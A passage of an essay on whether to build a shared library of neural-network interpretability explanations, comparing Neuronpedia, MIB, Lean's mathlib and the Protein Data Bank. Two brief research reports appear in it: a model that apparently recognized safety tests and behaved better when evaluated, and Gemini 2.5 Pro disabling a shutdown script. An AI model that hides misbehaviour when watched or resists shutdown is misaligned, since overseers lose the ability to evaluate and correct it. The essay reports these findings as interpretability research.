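| Left unexplained | About 2¹⁴ numbers | Empty |
| Limit on errors | Worst case for each part | Empty |
| Depends on | A theorem about all networks of this type | The ablation method and the measurement |

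The figures for the small network are averages from Gross and colleagues, and a real entry would give the network's own. Mathlib already has what one needs to write the claim in Lean:

```lean
def accuracy (M : (Fin 4 → Fin 64) → Fin 64) : ℚ :=
  (Finset.univ.filter fun x : Fin 4 → Fin 64 =>
    (∀ i, x i ≤ M x) ∧ ∃ i, x i = M x).card / 64 ^ 4
```

Here M is the network, x is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, and `x i` is one of them. `accuracy M` is the fraction of these lists for which the network's answer is in the list and no number in the list is larger. The claim is that `accuracy M` is at least 0.953. A complete formalization would also define M from the weights and specify how it rounds.

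The mechanism field needs its own evidence, because the proof guarantees only the accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that one pattern in the attention scores, in which larger numbers get more attention, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Removing the effect of the numbers' order on attention changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying works for every number above about 7, so it should fail only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists. Two of these facts come from calculations on the weights and one from an ablation, so a single entry needs several labels.

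"Left unexplained" is the number of values someone would still have to look up to predict everything the network does, if the explanation is right. Without an explanation, they would need a table of 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ lists, which is 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion. The explanation behind the cubic proof reduces this to about 16,000. Nobody can fill in this field for Llama, because a list of important heads doesn't determine the model's outputs.

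The error field is empty for a similar reason. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation, a compact proof runs a program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guarantee. A library could run any such program itself, much as mathlib runs the Lean kernel, but nobody has a V that returns a useful guarantee for a circuit in Llama.

Even the fields that look complete are weaker for Llama. The input field covers a few sentence patterns and leaves out nearly all the text the model will process. In one set of tests, Llama gave the right name only 71% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-2 small, so the entry has to specify whether the circuit should explain the mistakes as well as the correct answers.

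### What exists in 2026

The largest collection is Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin. It has more than five terabytes of data, and people can search over 50 million features and other directions in the activations of open models. In November 2026 it announced a release with 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community. A typical explanation, on Neuronpedia's page *oai_token-act-pair*, is a single line written by the language model gpt-5-nano about a neuron that responds to share certificates and ownership documents. The page also records the method and its settings, but the explanation doesn't specify a threshold, a set of texts, or the neuron's effect on the output.

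Attribution graphs contain more causal information. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws them for open models. The software, *circuit-tracer*, uses transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using a small number of active features. For a particular prompt, it calculates the direct effect of every active feature and input word on the other features and on the possible outputs. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Researchers can change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

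Each graph explains one output, so it can't show that the model would take the same steps on a slightly different prompt. An arrow from an error node shows that something mattered, but not what. The original graphs also didn't explain attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports an extension that does, available for one model with 1.7 billion weights.

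The same post describes Weightpedia, a smaller project whose claims come closer to being exact. It covers individual weights in a network that OpenAI trained on Python code. Its two creators set a weight to zero and measure how much the output changes on many pieces of code. They count the weight as understood if they can write a short program that correctly predicts when it matters. Anyone can run such a program and count its mistakes, which is impossible with a label like "share certificates".

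The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, sets common tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose four tasks, including picking the right name and simple arithmetic, and fixed which replacement text goes with each test sentence. They score a circuit C by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m is the lead of the right answer over the answer that fits the replacement text, N is the intact network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A method for finding circuits has to propose them at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. MIB then draws f as a curve and computes two areas, one under the curve and one between the curve and the line f = 1.

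Using two scores resolves a confusion in many circuit papers. A circuit that leaves out the heads that work against the right answer might have f = 1.67. This raises the first score, which rewards finding the parts that help, but worsens the second, because the circuit behaves differently from the network.

MIB keeps part of its data private, and the private sentences about names use names that don't appear in the public ones. But it ranks methods and doesn't collect explanations, so a researcher can't use it to look up how Llama does arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of measurement and replacement texts largely defines the task, so other reasonable choices might change the ranking.

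Together, these projects supply references, data, standard interventions and some common measurements. None has rules for combining results, and little prevents two entries from contradicting each other.

### Explanations go out of date

A theorem about prime numbers will be as useful in a century as it is now. A correct statement about GPT-2's weights will also stay true, since the weights are fixed, but people lose interest in it when a better model replaces GPT-2. The tools also need constant work. Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing for Google's Gemma 3 models in January 2026, and by November its list of models included Gemma 4. Researchers have to fit the Jacobian lens, a tool for studying what a model's activations contain, to each model separately. In July, Neuronpedia had versions for 36 models and was asking volunteers for more.

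Some knowledge should carry over from one model to another. Theorems about architectures, like those in the planned Lean library for interpretability theory, hold for any weights. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes even when different components carry it out. A library could therefore store the algorithm separately from the list of heads, together with a program that looks for it in each new model. Lin and colleagues describe a community project that makes a start on this by giving AI agents a standard way to repeat a paper's experiments on other models. Its author used it to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper, with the experiments run on six open models.

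Closed weights are harder to deal with. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is one of the most useful results in interpretability, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun it because the model's weights are closed.

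A company could run the library's tests on its own models and publish the results with a checksum of the weights. The checksum would show that two results were about the same model, but outsiders would still have to trust the company to report the results accurately. Mathlib's users don't have to trust contributors in this way, but for the most capable models such trust may be unavoidable.

### Physics in Lean

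Physicists have already had to decide what to do with claims that a proof assistant can only partly check. *HepLean* (2024) began putting definitions, calculations and theorems from high-energy physics into Lean, and a larger library called Physlib now covers subjects from electromagnetism to quantum information. A particle moving along a line might look like this:

```lean
structure Particle where
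  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The last line makes positive mass part of the definition, so nobody can construct a `Particle` without proving that its mass is positive. Lean can then verify that the kinetic energy ½mv² is never negative, but not that these three lines describe a real electron well. Lean checks only the first of three questions that *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* separates: whether the proof is correct, whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system in question.

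That is still useful, because formalization revealed that a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields had missed some edge cases in its stability condition. Physicists have also found partial answers to the second question. Many projects accept a new definition only with a proof that it has the expected properties, such as the right symmetries and behaviour in known special cases. New definitions of `Uses` or `Explains` could face a similar test on networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained one such network, with a known circuit for picking names. A definition that gave the wrong answer on that network would be unsuitable for Llama.

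Interpretability has an advantage on the third question because anyone with a network's weights can compute its behaviour without instruments. Researchers need to measure things as physicists do only when a claim is about the world outside the network, such as which questions people will ask it.

### The Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists made their field machine-workable without proofs. They work out the shapes of proteins by experiment, often by passing X-rays through crystals, and since 1971 they have shared the results through an archive called the Protein Data Bank. It started with seven structures and now has more than 200,000. Each entry gives the positions of the atoms and the experimental method. Since 2008, authors of crystal structures have also had to submit the underlying measurements, so anyone can recompute how well the structure fits them. The usual score is

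$$R = \frac{\sum |F_{\text{measured}} - F_{\text{predicted}}|}{\sum F_{\text{measured}}},$$

where each F is the strength of one X-ray reflection, and a lower R is better. Since researchers could lower R by fitting the structure to noise, they now routinely set aside 5–10% of the reflections and calculate the score on those separately.

Errors still get through. Geoffrey Chang's group retracted five papers after discovering in 2006 that a homemade program had swapped two columns of data. The group found the mistake because another group published the structure of a related protein and the two structures didn't match. A common format made such comparisons easy.

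Since 1994, researchers have also held a blind contest, CASP, every two years. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure first give the organizers its amino acid sequence, and contestants predict the shape. A standard score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on structures from the archive, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. Researchers could contribute to the archive and enter the contest without agreeing on a theory of how proteins fold.

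CASP works because contestants can't quickly determine the protein structures themselves, whereas anyone with a network's weights can run an experiment announced in advance in seconds and report the result as a prediction. In a contest for network explanations, the organizers would therefore have to choose the interventions after contestants had submitted their explanations. A separate program would then predict the results from the explanation alone. Explanations should also be much smaller than the network, or contestants could submit a copy of it.

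The comparison fails in an important way because a protein usually has close to one correct shape, while even the tiny XOR network had thousands of incompatible explanations. Several contestants could therefore contradict one another and still receive top scores.

### Should anyone build it now?

One reason to wait is that interpretability's basic units keep changing. A library designed in 2024 would probably have used the features of sparse autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team worked on them for much of that year and improved how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In MIB, the features were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model uses. Anyone who had defined `Represents` in terms of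 sparse autoencoder features would now have to start again.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers should judge their work by practical tasks that they can test on today's models and that connect to a specific safety goal. Simple methods are sometimes enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. They added a sentence giving shutdown priority, and the model then always complied, so a library of circuits would have added nothing.

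This argument applies especially to the entries that are easiest to complete, because a library could fill up with perfect entries on networks that nobody uses. The team considers toy networks, and even GPT-2 small, too different from current models to be good places to start.

Lan and colleagues answer the worry that methods change by pointing out that general techniques, such as replacing activations, have lasted. They expect early standards to be useful even if wrong, because such standards reveal where researchers disagree. They also think the literature may become too large and varied to organize later, which seems more likely now that AI agents can produce interpretability papers in large numbers.

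Others reject the emphasis on practical tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability must compete with simpler methods on a practical measure, the research that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not it leads to understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do basic science. It also welcomes shared infrastructure and datasets once researchers have identified a need for them, and accepts that a testable prediction from an explanation can itself be the task.

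The history of the Protein Data Bank suggests that the library could satisfy both sides by starting with measurements. An entry would record the exact weights, what somebody changed, on which inputs, and how the output responded. Such a record remains correct even if researchers stop believing in features or circuits, and any later theory has to account for it. Many of these records would take little compute to reproduce, so the library should be selective and favour surprising results, failed predictions and experiments that separate rival explanations. Definitions of "represents" and "explains" could come later, with several versions competing at first. Even schemes, which mathematicians already understood, took three attempts to define in Mathlib.

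Even this modest version needs maintainers. In a May 2026 talk, de Moura noted that formal mathematics had grown enough to need build systems, code review and release engineering, and that Lean FRO employed 20 engineers on donated money. Neuronpedia also depends on outside support, including from Anthropic. A library of explanations would need more upkeep for its size than mathlib does, because its maintainers would have to keep old models running and retest the explanations on new ones.
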